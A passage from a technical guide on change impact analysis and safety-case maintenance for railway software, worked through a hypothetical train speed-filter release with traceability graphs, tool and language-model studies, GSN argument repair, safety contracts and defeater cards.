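| Stopping-distance calculation | 2.3 | To be decided | Affected | Uses the same 0.3 seconds |
| Safety case | 3.2 | 3.3 | Affected | Cites the timing and hazard analyses |
| Door control | 3.2 | 3.2 | Not affected | Gets its "train stopped" signal directly from the wheel sensors, and still meets its deadline with a 98-millisecond worst case |
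| Driver's display | 2.2 | 2.2 | Not affected | Runs on its own processor and takes the speed before the filter |
| Track database | 12.0 | 12.0 | Not affected | The new release reads the same fields in the same format |
| Compiler | 9.4 | 9.4 | Not affected | Version and settings match the record for release 3.2 |

The track database entry also meets a separate CENELEC requirement. Before anyone installs revised software, the developer must either establish that it works with the existing application data or revise the data.

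**Tests**

- Repeat the steady-speed test at 165 km/h, where the limit is 160.
- Repeat all tests of the brake-request task.
- Measure processor time with every task under its heaviest load.
- Run the new acceleration test, in which a simulated train speeds up through 160 km/h.
- Replay speed readings from trains that braked needlessly on wet rails.

**Open risks**

1. A false low reading just as the train passes its limit would delay the request by one more cycle, to 0.398 seconds. Release 3.2 would have taken 0.295 seconds in the same situation. The safety engineer must decide whether the 0.3-second assumption has to hold when a reading is false. If it does, the team must change the filter or recalculate the stopping distances before release.
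2. Two false high readings within three can still cause needless braking. The operator will report any cases.
3. The postponed door-sensor check and diagnostic log need 2.5 milliseconds between them, and only 2 remain for release 3.4.

**Approvals**

| Decision | Status |
|---|---|
| Major or minor change | Decision and reasons attached; copies sent to the validator and the assessor |
| Permission to implement | Change board signed on 9 March |
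| Permission to release | Unsigned; needs the validator, the assessor and the authority named in the maintenance plan, after risk 1 is closed |

### Why "not affected" needs a reason

Approval of release 3.3 would rest partly on new evidence and partly on evidence from release 3.2. Each "not affected" entry is a decision to keep relying on the old evidence. The FAA's 2003 order required analysis of control flow, data flow, memory use or timing to support that decision.

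If an engineer wrongly labels door control as affected, testers lose a few days on unnecessary tests. Wrongly labeling it as not affected is more serious. The testers work from the same record, so nobody tests door control, and the mistake can stay hidden until the release is in service.

A reviewer can only take it on trust that door control is not affected unless the entry gives a reason. If the reason is that door control gets its signal directly from the wheel sensors, the reviewer can check this in the interface specification. The reason also helps later readers. If a developer makes the doors use the filtered speed in release 3.5, anyone who reads the old entry can see that it no longer applies.

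A blank field on a form is worse than a bare statement, because it could mean that the engineer checked the item or forgot it. Under ISO (2018), a developer who claims compliance without meeting a requirement must either show that the requirement doesn't apply or give a rationale for someone to evaluate. Impact analysis could reasonably follow the same rule.

A reason for "not affected" should also address timing as well as the content of the data. The 2003 order listed conditions for reusing approved software in another project, including unchanged data, the same target computer, the same operational use, and inputs of an equivalent type and range. The train's brake-request task meets all of these, but the filter still affects it because its speed input now lags further behind the train's actual speed. The order separately ruled out any adverse effect on safety margins, which would catch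 the problem if someone calculated the delay.

Nobody can write a separate reason for every function in a million lines of code. Engineers can group items that share a reason, and the FAA's order allowed a briefer analysis for less critical systems. Long lists also tempt people to reuse old answers. One senior developer told Borg and colleagues that even a quick analysis takes an hour or two "if you fill it in honestly, without copy-paste". Another interviewee said he couldn't tell whether his own answers were true, because only he judged them. A second person should therefore check the reasons, and any item whose reason doesn't convince them should be recorded as affected.

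## Finding the affected work products

The record for release 3.3 labels nine work products as new, modified or affected and four as not affected. An engineer had to pick those nine from everything in the release, which could include many thousands of items on a real train. No single method finds them all. Trace links lead to items that someone connected in advance. Code analysis finds dependencies that nobody wrote down, and timing and memory checks cover functions that share a computer. Experienced engineers recall some of the rest.

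### Following trace links

An engineer can treat traceability records as a graph, with a point for each work product and an arrow for each link. An arrow from A to B means that someone should recheck B if A changes. The table lists the arrows for eight work products on the train.

| If this changes | Check these again |
|---|---|
| Speed calculation | Brake-request task, timing analysis |
| Brake-request task | Brake-request tests, timing analysis |
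| Timing analysis | Hazard analysis |
| Hazard analysis | Stopping-distance calculation |
| Door control | Timing analysis |
| Track database | Stopping-distance calculation |
| Brake-request tests | None |
| Stopping-distance calculation | None |

A person or a tool then follows the arrows outwards from the change:

1. Mark every changed item and put it on a to-do list.
2. Take the first item off the list.
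3. Follow each arrow from that item. If it leads to an unmarked item, mark that item and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

The procedure marks every item that a path of arrows connects to a changed item. Mathematicians call this reachability. The procedure marks each item at most once, so it always ends, even if some arrows form a loop. For the new speed filter, it runs as follows.

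| Item taken off the list | Newly marked | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Speed calculation | Brake-request task, timing analysis | Brake-request task, timing analysis |
| Brake-request task | Brake-request tests | Timing analysis, brake-request tests |
| Timing analysis | Hazard analysis | Brake-request tests, hazard analysis |
| Brake-request tests | None | Hazard analysis |
| Hazard analysis | Stopping-distance calculation | Stopping-distance calculation |
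| Stopping-distance calculation | None | Empty |

Six items are marked, but door control and the track database are not. The marked items are only candidates, so an engineer still has to decide whether the change affects each one.

Most trace links record a relationship, such as "this function implements that requirement", but not which way a change would spread. Without the direction of the arrows, a cautious engineer who followed every link both ways would mark all eight items here as affected, and nearly everything in a large system.

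Searching a single release's graph may also miss affected work products, because only the old graph shows what used a deleted component and only the new one shows what an added component touches. The algorithm in *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) therefore searches the old system model starting from the deleted and modified elements, and the new model starting from the added and modified ones. It then uses trace links to find the parts of the safety argument that need revision.

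### Where the graph fails

The procedure misses any item that it can reach only through an unrecorded arrow. If nobody had recorded the arrow from the timing analysis to the hazard analysis, the procedure would stop after marking four items. It would miss the hazard analysis and the stopping-distance calculation, which matter most for safety.

Shared resources cause a different failure. Door control takes no data from the speed calculation, so no arrow leads to it, but both run on the same processor. If the new filter took too long, the doors could respond late. The engineer can fix this by adding processor time to the graph as its own item, with arrows to and from every task that uses it. A change to any task then marks all the others as affected. This produces many false alarms, but the engineer can clear them together by showing that all the tasks still finish within 98 of the available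 100 milliseconds.

Undocumented assumptions are harder to deal with because the graph contains nothing to link to. For example, a monitoring program might report a frozen sensor whenever it receives the same speed twice in a row, because its programmer assumed, without writing it down, that raw readings from a moving train practically never repeat. The new filter outputs the middle value of the last three readings. At a steady speed with random errors, the same reading is the middle one in two successive cycles about a third of the time, so the monitor would report a working sensor as frozen several times a second. A link from the speed calculation to the monitor would prompt someone to check the monitor, but they would still have to work out the assumption from the code.

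### Dependencies in the code

Code analysis can recover some links that nobody recorded. A static tool reads the program without running it and lists the functions that call a changed function or use a variable that the changed function sets. A dynamic tool records what happens while the program runs. *Exploring the Effects of History Length and Age* notes that static analysis tends to overestimate the impact of a change, while dynamic analysis can slow the program considerably. Dynamic analysis also covers only the situations that someone chose to run.

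A third approach uses the project's change history. If developers have changed the speed calculation and a particular configuration file together in most past releases, the two probably depend on each other, even if the code contains no visible connection. This method can also find links between code and documents. It is of little use for new components, which have no history, and it misses documents that engineers have always forgotten to update, because the history doesn't link them to the code.

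DO-178C has an objective for airborne software that covers two kinds of dependency between components. Data coupling means that one component relies on data that another can alter. Control coupling means that one component influences whether, when or in what order another runs. The FAA points out that data coupling analysis and control coupling analysis differ in type and purpose, and that a developer needs both to meet the objective.

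The brake-request task depends on the speed calculation through data coupling, because it uses the calculated speed, and through control coupling, because it has to run after the calculation in each cycle. If a developer swapped the order of the two tasks, the speed data would keep the same name, format and range, so a check of data coupling could find nothing wrong. But the brake-request task would then use the speed from the previous cycle, which would add nearly a tenth of a second to the delay when release 3.3 has only 2 milliseconds to spare.

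According to the FAA, both analyses rely on good design documents, especially specifications of the interfaces and dependencies between components. Without them, an engineer can find out how two components interact now but can't easily tell which interactions the designers intended.

### Timing and memory

To check timing and memory, the engineer starts from a resource and determines whether everything that uses it still fits. For processor time, the engineer adds up the tasks' longest execution times again. For memory, the engineer compares the space available with the space needed for the new program, its data and its deepest chain of function calls.

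Measuring only the task that changed isn't always enough. Processors keep recently used instructions and data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If the speed calculation grows, it may push another task's data out of the cache, and that task then runs more slowly even though nobody edited it.

The FAA's list of foreseeable software errors is a useful checklist. It includes poor cache and interrupt management, competition for shared resources, memory overflow, and counters that pass their maximum and restart from zero. A 32-bit counter that ticks every 10 milliseconds restarts after 497 days. If a developer makes it tick every millisecond for greater precision, it restarts in less than 50 days. A train that stays powered for two months would then reach a state that no earlier release had reached in service, and a test of a few hours would not reveal it. The FAA recommends considering runtime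 protection, particularly at levels A and B, because static analysis alone may not be adequate.

### Expert review

After all these checks, someone who knows the system reviews the list and adds what is missing. *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* by Borg, Alégroth and Runeson (2017) covers how engineers do this. It is based on the same 14 interviews in Sweden and India as the estimates of 50 to 100 hours a year. The interviews took place before April 2015, so they describe practice from more than eleven years ago.

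The company had spent heavily on traceability and kept links in both directions between requirements, design, code and tests. But only three of the 14 interviewees found the links very useful for impact analysis, and three said they didn't help at all. Some knew the connections from memory. Others had trouble accessing the links, which were spread over an architecture model, a large spreadsheet and tables inside individual documents. Links for older parts of the system were incomplete. All but one interviewee asked colleagues for help, especially about old parts with little documentation.

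The researchers also asked ten of the engineers how they knew that an analysis was complete, or that a change had no effect outside the code. Most relied on experience. One had searched the architecture model and the documents before concluding that there was no impact, and said, "Either there was nothing to find, or I didn't find it." The researchers concluded that engineers decide mainly by experience and gut feeling, and considered this insufficient for safety-critical work.

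According to the 2016 paper on the same interviews, none of the engineers discussed source code as a major difficulty. They struggled to identify the affected requirements, documents and tests. Both papers describe one company with a SIL 2 product, and a single researcher conducted all the interviews. The findings show how impact analysis can go in a well-organised company, but not how common each problem is.

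### How much of the work is manual

The survey by de la Vara and colleagues covers far more companies in less depth. Between November 2013 and January 2014, they advertised a 20-minute online questionnaire in LinkedIn groups, on mailing lists and through their own contacts. They received 97 valid responses from 28 countries and 16 application domains, of which aerospace was the largest. The respondents had dealt with 47 safety standards between them.

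One question was about how much tools helped when a particular type of work product changed. The table combines the three highest levels of automation, in which a tool at least suggests which items might be affected.

| What changed | Fully manual analysis | Tool at least suggests affected items |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability records | 25% | 48% |
| Source code | 32% | 52% |
| Requirements | 40% | 26% |
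| Safety analysis results | 41% | 36% |
| Safety cases | 56% | 16% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68% | 11% |

Tools helped least with assumptions, where trace graphs also fail, and most with source code, which the interviewed engineers found least troublesome. Respondents named 98 different tools, and general-purpose programs such as Excel and Word were common.

Half of the respondents who answered a question about difficulties had insufficient tool support in most or all of their projects. A third found it hard that often to determine how a change affected safety. Experienced respondents reported such problems almost as often as newcomers, so experience alone doesn't seem to remove them.

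The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers couldn't estimate how many people do this work, so the percentages may not represent the industry. The percentages are also nearly thirteen years old. Newer research has mostly tested tools, so it's unclear how much everyday practice has changed.

### Choosing the tests to repeat

Once engineers have a list of affected items, they can look up the tests linked to each one. They also have to check whether any existing test measures the property in doubt and, if none does, write a new one, as with the acceleration test for release 3.3.

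A tool can select code tests automatically by comparing two versions of a program and working out which tests the differences could affect. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) reports that Chianti, one such tool for Java, identified an average of 52% of the unit tests for a program called Daikon as affected by changes, so selection would have skipped just under half of them. An engineer at the control-systems company likewise said that his team ran half of its functional tests for each delivery.

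Tests with an indirect connection to the change are the hard part. A senior developer there said that the impact form was supposed to cover them too, and called them "quite difficult". A team that can't identify them reliably should consider running everything. A full re-test is also safer when:

- a new compiler, operating system or processor could change how every part of the program behaves
- the release combines many changes, or leaves little spare time or memory
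- the change affects an old component with incomplete trace links
- the full set of tests costs little to run

Suppose a developer has 600 automated tests that take three minutes each. Running all of them takes 30 hours of machine time, and running a selection of 80 takes four. For a company with two releases a year, running the tests for an extra 26 hours is easier than justifying the selection. Tests that require a real train and a closed track are much more expensive, so it is worth putting more effort into selecting them.

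Running every test doesn't replace impact analysis, because it only repeats tests that already exist, and the old tests could not have caught the delay in the ten-reading filter.

### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a person or tool finds affected items. Recall is the share of affected items that the search finds, and precision is the share of reported items that are truly affected.

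Suppose a change affects 40 items and a tool reports 50, of which 32 are right:

- Recall = 32 / 40 = 0.80, so the tool misses eight affected items.
- Precision = 32 / 50 = 0.64, so 18 of its reports are false alarms.

At half an hour each, the 18 false alarms would take an engineer nine hours to dismiss. The eight misses are more serious because each has the same effect as wrongly recording an item as "not affected", so nobody checks that item again before release.

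Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.71 in this example. F1 weights recall and precision equally, so it understates how serious a miss is in safety work. The related F2 score gives recall more weight.

High recall is of little use by itself, since a tool could achieve perfect recall by reporting every item in the system. Too many false alarms can also lead people to overlook correct suggestions. During a real change, nobody knows how many items are actually affected, so a team can measure precision by reviewing the reported items but can only estimate recall.

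### Tools that learn from past changes

Few impact analysis tools have been tried in industry. One exception is ImpRec, which Borg, Wnuk and colleagues describe in *Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System* (2016). They developed it for the control-systems company in the interviews, to find affected documents and tests outside the code.

ImpRec uses a network that links old issue reports to the items engineers listed as affected by each one. The project's data page, *Recommendation System for Change Impact Analysis*, describes how the researchers extracted these links from the issue tracker and more than ten years of impact analysis reports. When an engineer enters the text of a new issue, the tool finds old issues with similar wording, follows their links and ranks the items it reaches.

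The researchers first replayed 12 years of issue reports and tested the tool on those from a later 18-month period. *From Bugs to Decision Support* (Borg, 2015) gives the detailed results. The first ten suggestions contained about 40% of the affected items, with a precision of 0.05, or one correct suggestion in twenty. With 50 suggestions, the best version found 54% of the affected items. About a fifth of the affected items had never appeared in an earlier report, so the tool could not suggest them.

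Two teams used ImpRec in 43 search sessions and confirmed that it had suggested something relevant in 30 of them. They overlooked 19 of the 49 correct suggestions that the researchers could check against the final reports. If engineers overlooked the same share of the 32 correct reports in the earlier example, they would act on only about 20 of the 40 affected items. This comparison may be too pessimistic, because ImpRec's lists contained far more false alarms than that example. Still, a tool's recall is an upper limit on what its users will find with it.

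The trial also uncovered gaps in the company's own analyses. Users confirmed that 78 suggested items were affected, and 29 of these were missing from the formal impact reports. This counts in the tool's favour, but it also casts some doubt on the measured recall, because the researchers had used such reports as the correct answers. Any item that both the engineers and the tool missed would not have lowered the recall figure.

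### Language models

A language model can connect a change with a requirement even when the two use different words. In *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis*, Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) tested this on 192 requirements for a satellite data link. They described 11 changes and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the affected requirements, which numbered 33 in total. Their method shows the model all the requirements together, has it recheck those it did not select, and then filters out unlikely candidates.

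| Method | Found, out of 33 | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 28 | 5 | 30 |
| Full method with background text on satellites | 30 | 3 | 35 |
| Same model, one requirement at a time, no filtering | 33 | 0 | 252 |
| Similarity of wording above a fixed threshold | 31 | 2 | 2,072 |

The full method reached an average recall of 85.7%, and a person had to review only 3.0% of the requirements, or five to six per change. Adding background text from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles raised average recall to 95.8% and the share to review to 3.4%. That average gives each change equal weight, however many requirements it affects. Across all changes, the method found 30 of the 33 affected requirements, or 91%.

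One change cited a guideline on electromagnetic compatibility. Without background text, the model missed requirements about the equipment's surroundings that didn't mention the guideline. Many false alarms came from shared terminology without a real dependency.

The researchers chose their method because it balanced recall against review effort. A team working on SIL 4 software might prefer to ask about one requirement at a time, which missed nothing in this test but produced 285 suggestions instead of 58. Whether the same would hold for thousands of requirements is unknown.

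Results for source code are weaker. Stengg and colleagues tested static analysis combined with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 263 past changes to 22 open-source Java projects. They had labelled 1,931 changed items by hand as belonging to the original change, resulting from it or unrelated to it. Their best version, which used three specialised agents, reached F1 scores of 29% to 33%, depending on how strictly they matched names.

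Those scores may not carry over to safety work, because the labels cover only code that developers changed. In the train example, the brake-request task is affected but its code stays the same. If a tool reported that task, this kind of test would count the report as a false alarm, although a safety engineer would want to see it.

Both studies used models that newer ones outperform, so the scores probably understate what is possible now. Researchers are also moving closer to safety-critical engineering. *LOGIC* (2026) is a benchmark for change impact in aerospace electrical systems, and *DRILS* (2026) uses dependencies between requirements to guide a language model.

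### What an assessor could accept

An assessor's main concern should be what the team does with a tool's output. Suppose engineers write their own list of affected work products first, then run the tool and check anything it adds. If the tool misses an item, their list is no worse than before. An assessor could accept this use fairly easily, even for a language model that nobody can fully explain, provided the engineers do the first analysis themselves. That condition needs monitoring, since one ImpRec user said of its ranking, "I started trusting it".

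Using a tool to decide that an item is not affected demands much more of the tool, because any affected item it misses goes into the release unchecked. De la Vara and colleagues write that in many industries, people must formally review a tool's output unless the tool is qualified, meaning that a formal process has shown its output to be suitable. They mention one traceability tool, Reqtify, that is qualified for avionics and railways. DO-178C requires qualification if a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies the output.

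A conventional tool that follows trace links has one correct output for any given graph, so a developer can test whether it follows every link. These tests do not show whether the graph is complete. A language model has no comparable specification, so evidence that it finds the affected work products would have to come largely from its results on changes whose effects are already known.

Existing studies are far too small to show that a miss rate is below 1%. With three misses among 33 affected requirements, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 2% to 24%, treating the requirements as independent. To show a rate below 1% with the same confidence, a developer would need about 300 affected items with no misses.

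A developer could gather such evidence by running the tool on the company's past changes and comparing the results with the known effects of each change. Because old impact reports are incomplete, the known effects should include those found later through failed tests or faults in service. The assessor could then look for what the missed effects had in common. If most involved timing, for example, the team could keep using the tool to find affected documents and check timing separately.

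The evidence would apply only to the version and settings that the developer tested. Etezadi and colleagues normally kept at least the top half of the model's ranked list during filtering. When they lowered that minimum to the top quarter, they found 24 affected requirements instead of 28. The supplier of an online model may also update it. The developer should record the model version, instructions and settings with each analysis, and repeat the replay whenever any of them changes.

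## Repairing the safety argument

Once engineers know which work products a change affects, they have to work out how the change affects the safety case. For release 3.3 of the train software, the affected items include the timing analysis, the hazard analysis and the stopping-distance calculation. An out-of-date analysis does little harm if other evidence supports the same claim, but it can undermine the whole case if it is the only support for a claim the case depends on.

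### Drawing the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. A goal is a claim, and a strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. A solution is a piece of evidence at the bottom of the diagram. Context statements set the conditions under which a claim applies, and assumptions are statements taken as true. One kind of arrow links a goal to whatever supports it, and another links it to its context and assumptions.

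The table shows part of an argument for release 3.2, the version before the new speed filter.

| Label | Type | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | A train that exceeds its speed limit stops before it reaches danger | Top of the argument |
| C1 | Context | Lines with limits up to 160 km/h, as listed in track database 12.0 | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue separately about requesting the brakes and stopping the train | G1 |
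| G2 | Goal | The software requests the brakes within 0.3 seconds of the train passing its limit | S1 |
| A1 | Assumption | At most one speed reading is false as the train passes its limit | G2 |
| E1 | Evidence | Timing analysis 1.8 | G2 |
| E2 | Evidence | Steady-speed test report for release 3.2 | G2 |
| G3 | Goal | The train stops within the available distance | S1 |
| A2 | Assumption | The brake request comes within 0.3 seconds | G3 |
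| E3 | Evidence | Stopping-distance calculation 2.3 | G3 |

G2 and A2 contain the same figure. The software team has to show that the software meets it, while the braking engineers assume that it does. In release 3.2 the software met it even with one false reading, because the request took 0.295 seconds in that case.

### Tracing the damage

Kelly and McDermid use such diagrams to repair an argument in five steps:

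1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case.
2. Express the challenge in terms of particular elements in the diagram.
3. Trace the damage through the argument.
4. Choose a repair.
5. Carry it out.

A new release is an obvious reason to begin step 1, but other challenges arise without a release. Failure data from service may contradict an earlier estimate, or an operator may want to run old equipment past its planned life. Kelly and McDermid therefore want operators to look for challenges routinely.

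In the train example, the challenge is the first open risk in the record for release 3.3. If a false low reading arrives just as the train passes its limit, the software now takes 0.398 seconds to request the brakes. In step 2, the engineer puts a cross over E1, because the old timing analysis no longer describes the software. The new result can't support G2, and G1 has no support without G2.

Damage spreads differently depending on where it starts.

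| What changes | Where the damage can spread | Example on the train |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Up to the goals that rely on it, then to the goals above them | New timing results undermine G2, then G1 |
| A claim | Up to the goals it supports, down to its own support, and across to its context | If G2 allows 0.4 seconds, engineers must recheck G1, E1, E2 and A1 |
| Context or an assumption | To every goal attached to it and everything below them, then upwards | If two false readings in a row are possible, A1 fails and puts G2, E1, E2 and G1 in doubt |

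Context changes can spread furthest because lower goals inherit the context of the goals above them. If the operator started running the trains on a 200 km/h line, C1 would no longer hold, and the whole argument would need to be reviewed again even though the software had not changed.

These rules are deliberately pessimistic. They identify everything the change might damage, and an engineer then decides which items need work. Kelly and McDermid suggest noting on the diagram why an item needs no change, much as the impact record should give a reason for each "not affected" entry.

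The diagram also has gaps. No arrow connects G2 to A2, so an engineer who follows the damage upwards from E1 could miss that A2 is now false too. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that one piece of evidence can depend on another in ways the diagram doesn't show, and that engineers must sort out those effects before using the diagram. A graph of trace links can help because it connects the timing analysis to the stopping-distance calculation through the hazard analysis.

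### Choosing and carrying out a repair

The traced path often suggests where to make the repair. In Kelly and McDermid's example, service experience contradicts an analysis of how a component fails. This undermines the claim about the component's reliability, then the system's estimated failure rate, and finally the claim that the system is safe. Fitting a more reliable component would restore each claim in turn.

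Kelly and McDermid recommend considering a weaker requirement, a narrower context or additional evidence. They also allow for a change to the design. The train's developer could try any of these:

- **Weaken the requirement.** G2 could allow 0.4 seconds. At 160 km/h the train travels another 4.4 metres in the extra tenth of a second, so the braking engineers would have to recalculate the stopping distances.
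- **Narrow the context.** The software could enforce every speed limit 1 km/h lower. For a train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared, this saves more distance than the delay costs. But it needs a new track database, which is another change to analyse.
- **Find more evidence.** Recordings from wet-rail journeys might show that false low readings occur only during braking, when wheels slide, and never as a train accelerates past its limit. The 0.3-second claim could then stand, with a stricter assumption in place of A1.
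- **Change the design.** A different filter might reject false readings with less delay.

Suppose the team weakens the requirement. Kelly and McDermid repair the argument from the highest damaged claim down, so that nobody prepares evidence for a claim that is about to change. The wording of G1 can stay. G2 now allows 0.4 seconds, with the new timing analysis and the release 3.3 test reports as evidence. A2 changes to match, and a new stopping-distance calculation replaces E3. The software requirements and hazard analysis need the new figure too.

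If the new calculation shows that a train would pass the danger point at even one signal, G3 fails and the team has to go back to step 4. Each repair is also a change, so it can cause problems elsewhere.

A comfortable margin can limit how much of the safety argument has to change. Kelly and McDermid describe a reactor whose protection system must respond in less than 5 seconds. An analysis of the code put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and tests supported the same requirement. Engineers then found a fault in the analysis tool. They could have relied on the tests for a while, but that would have left a weaker argument, so Kelly and McDermid favour repeating the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new answer were 2.9 seconds, still well under the limit, the engineers would need to update only one claim.

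Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's "crumple zone". The train has almost no margin, since its worst case is 298 milliseconds against a limit of 300 even without a false reading. Their reactor example shows how the method works, but they don't report how many effects engineers catch or miss with it.

### Calculating margins in advance

Engineers can calculate some margins before anyone proposes a change. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat do this with fault trees in *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and gives each failure a probability. Sensitivity analysis finds how far one failure probability can rise before the system exceeds its limit.

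Suppose the limit for a dangerous event is 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The event happens if both channels of a redundant pair fail, which has a probability of 1 × 10⁻⁸, or if a third part fails, which has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹. The total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, well below the limit.

If only the third part gets worse, its probability can rise to:

1 × 10⁻⁷ − 1 × 10⁻⁸ = 9 × 10⁻⁸

That is 45 times its present value. Jaradat and colleagues divide the permitted increase by the present value, which gives 44 here. They rank failures by this ratio, and the failure with the lowest ratio is the most sensitive.

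The pair has less room. If its channels fail independently, each with a probability of 1 × 10⁻⁴, the limits are as follows.

| What gets worse | Present value | Highest acceptable value | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third part only | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 45 |
| One channel only | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 |
| Both channels equally | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 |

Jaradat and colleagues applied the method to a hypothetical aircraft braking system from an industry guideline. The probability of losing braking commands had to stay below 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per flight, and they assumed a current value of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The most sensitive failure was a monitor wrongly reporting a fault, whose probability could rise to about 40 times its current value before the system exceeded the limit. The failure probability of the electronics in one of the two redundant channels could rise nearly a thousandfold,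 because the other channel would usually still work.

Engineers record each margin in a safety contract, which links a guarantee to the assumptions behind it. The monitor's contract guarantees that the whole system stays within its limit as long as only the monitor gets worse, it does so by no more than a stated amount, its failures stay independent of others, and the logic of the fault tree doesn't change. If a change breaks one of these assumptions, engineers look up the claims attached to the contract.

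The published contract for the monitor wrongly allows an increase of 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. That figure is the highest total value, and the correct maximum increase is 3.15 × 10⁻⁵. An engineer who followed the contract literally could push the system to 3.38 × 10⁻⁵, just over its limit. A tool that compared new failure rates with the contract would make the same mistake every time.

The original method also allows only one failure probability to rise at a time. Jaradat and Bate point out in *Deriving Hierarchical Safety Contracts* that replacing the power supply in one channel may well mean replacing it in the other. Their extended version shares the spare margin among all the failures in the tree, so several probabilities can rise at once. Each failure therefore gets a smaller allowance, and the monitor's falls from about 40 times its present probability to 22 times.

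In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Maintenance of Systems and Safety Cases*, Jaradat and Bate (2017) tried three replacement power supplies in the same braking system, fitting the new model in both channels each time.

| Failure probability of each supply | Result for the whole system | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 6.75 × 10⁻⁵ (present model) | 1.50 × 10⁻⁶ | Within the limit |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ | Existing contracts for each channel still hold |
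| 5 × 10⁻³ | 2.81 × 10⁻⁵ | A contract higher in the tree absorbs the change |
| 6 × 10⁻³ | 3.94 × 10⁻⁵ | The system exceeds its limit of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Even in the mildest case, someone has to check the argument by hand, because it still describes the old power supply. After an acceptable change, Jaradat and Bate recalculate every margin from what remains. This accounts for small changes that add up, because the next change starts with a smaller margin.

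### Does this work for software?

Failure probabilities suit parts that wear out or break at random. A software design fault, however, produces the same failure every time the same inputs arrive in the same state. How often the failure happens depends on how often those conditions arise, and engineers usually can't estimate that well enough to put a probability in a fault tree.

Software also weakens the assumption that redundant channels fail independently. In the earlier example, suppose 1% of each channel's failures come from a software fault that both channels share. The probability that both fail together is then 1 × 10⁻⁶, which is ten times the limit for the whole system. A release could introduce such a fault without changing the failure rate of either channel on its own.

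In *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, Jaradat and Bate accept that their techniques can be less useful for software changes, so they apply the same idea to timing, which engineers can measure or calculate. Their sample contract states that a task takes no more than 10 milliseconds if it is built with a particular compiler, runs without interruption, and uses a particular processor at a set speed with its caches turned off. The method would work well for the train. With no false readings, the time to request braking can grow by only 2 milliseconds, or 0.7%, from 298 before the 0.3-second claim fails. An engineer who saw that margin would know to treat any change to the speed calculation with care.

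Jaradat and Salameh take a non-quantitative approach in *A Safety-Centric Change Management Framework by Tailoring Agile and V-Model Processes*. They build contracts from the layers of safety requirements in ISO 26262. Each contract guarantees one requirement, assuming that the more detailed requirements beneath it hold, and links to the related design elements and tests. The framework is for software changes that don't alter the system's structure.

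This covers the design faults that failure rates leave out, but only where someone has written the right requirement. It would not have caught the original ten-reading filter, because the train's software requirements set no limit on delay. The timing version seems the more convincing reply, though it covers only one way software can go wrong. Jaradat and Bate still listed testing their techniques in case studies as future work.

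### What reviews of the research found

*Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) reviews the published methods for keeping a safety case up to date. It describes industry practice as manual, error-prone and expensive, even though researchers have proposed several partly automated methods.

The review found that those methods mark more of the safety case as affected than a change affects, rarely measure how serious the effect is, and give advice on updating the case for only a few kinds of change. Cârlan and colleagues note that the excess marking comes from pessimism, which is a deliberate choice in Kelly and McDermid's method. On a large safety case, dismissing the false alarms could take longer than repairing the argument.

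A related review, *Security Assurance Cases* (2021), compared 51 papers on similar arguments about security. Many explained why such arguments matter, but the papers offered little practical help with building and maintaining them.

Later work tries to reduce the false alarms. According to *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), one recent method follows trace links from the system into the safety case but needs a person to remove the false alarms. Another method works only with a particular template for machine-learned components. The paper's own approach uses templates with a precise formal meaning, which allows a finer analysis of what a change affects. This should help most with arguments that engineers can express formally, and its benefit is less clear for a claim such as "drivers respond to the warning buzzer".

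### Recording reasons for doubt

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim in a safety case. It usually takes the form of an "unless" clause, as in "the software requests the brakes within 0.3 seconds, unless a false low reading arrives as the train passes its limit." Engineers can write defeaters while building the original argument, so they don't have to start from nothing when the software later changes.

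Many teams poorly document defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim in the safety argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) surveys 46 papers and proposes 16 criteria for documenting them. The paper's card records which claim is in doubt and why, who raised the doubt, when and where it applies, what the team has done about it, and any remaining risk. It also has a version number and a status.

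Their main example is a drone that must detect and avoid other aircraft. The safety argument relied on several sensors to back one another up. In glare or partial cloud, the sensors could disagree, and the drone would switch between avoiding an object and ignoring it. Poor calibration made this worse, because combining the readings amplified errors that the sensors shared. The team limited how closely the camera could point towards the sun, but not every airframe could use this fix. The card therefore remains open and lists the risk of missing another aircraft.

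A shorter card for the train's release 3.2 might have looked like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim in doubt | G2: the software requests the brakes within 0.3 seconds |
| Reason for doubt | A false low reading as the train passes its limit delays the request by one cycle |
| Response | Release 3.2 still makes the request in 0.295 seconds |
| When to look again | Any change to the speed calculation or to the processor's workload |
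| Remaining risk | Two false low readings in a row |
| Status | Mitigated |

The "when to look again" field is the most useful for change impact analysis. A developer who searched the cards before writing the new filter would have found the problem on the first day. Many published defeaters are too vague to help like this. Gohar and colleagues found several that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work".

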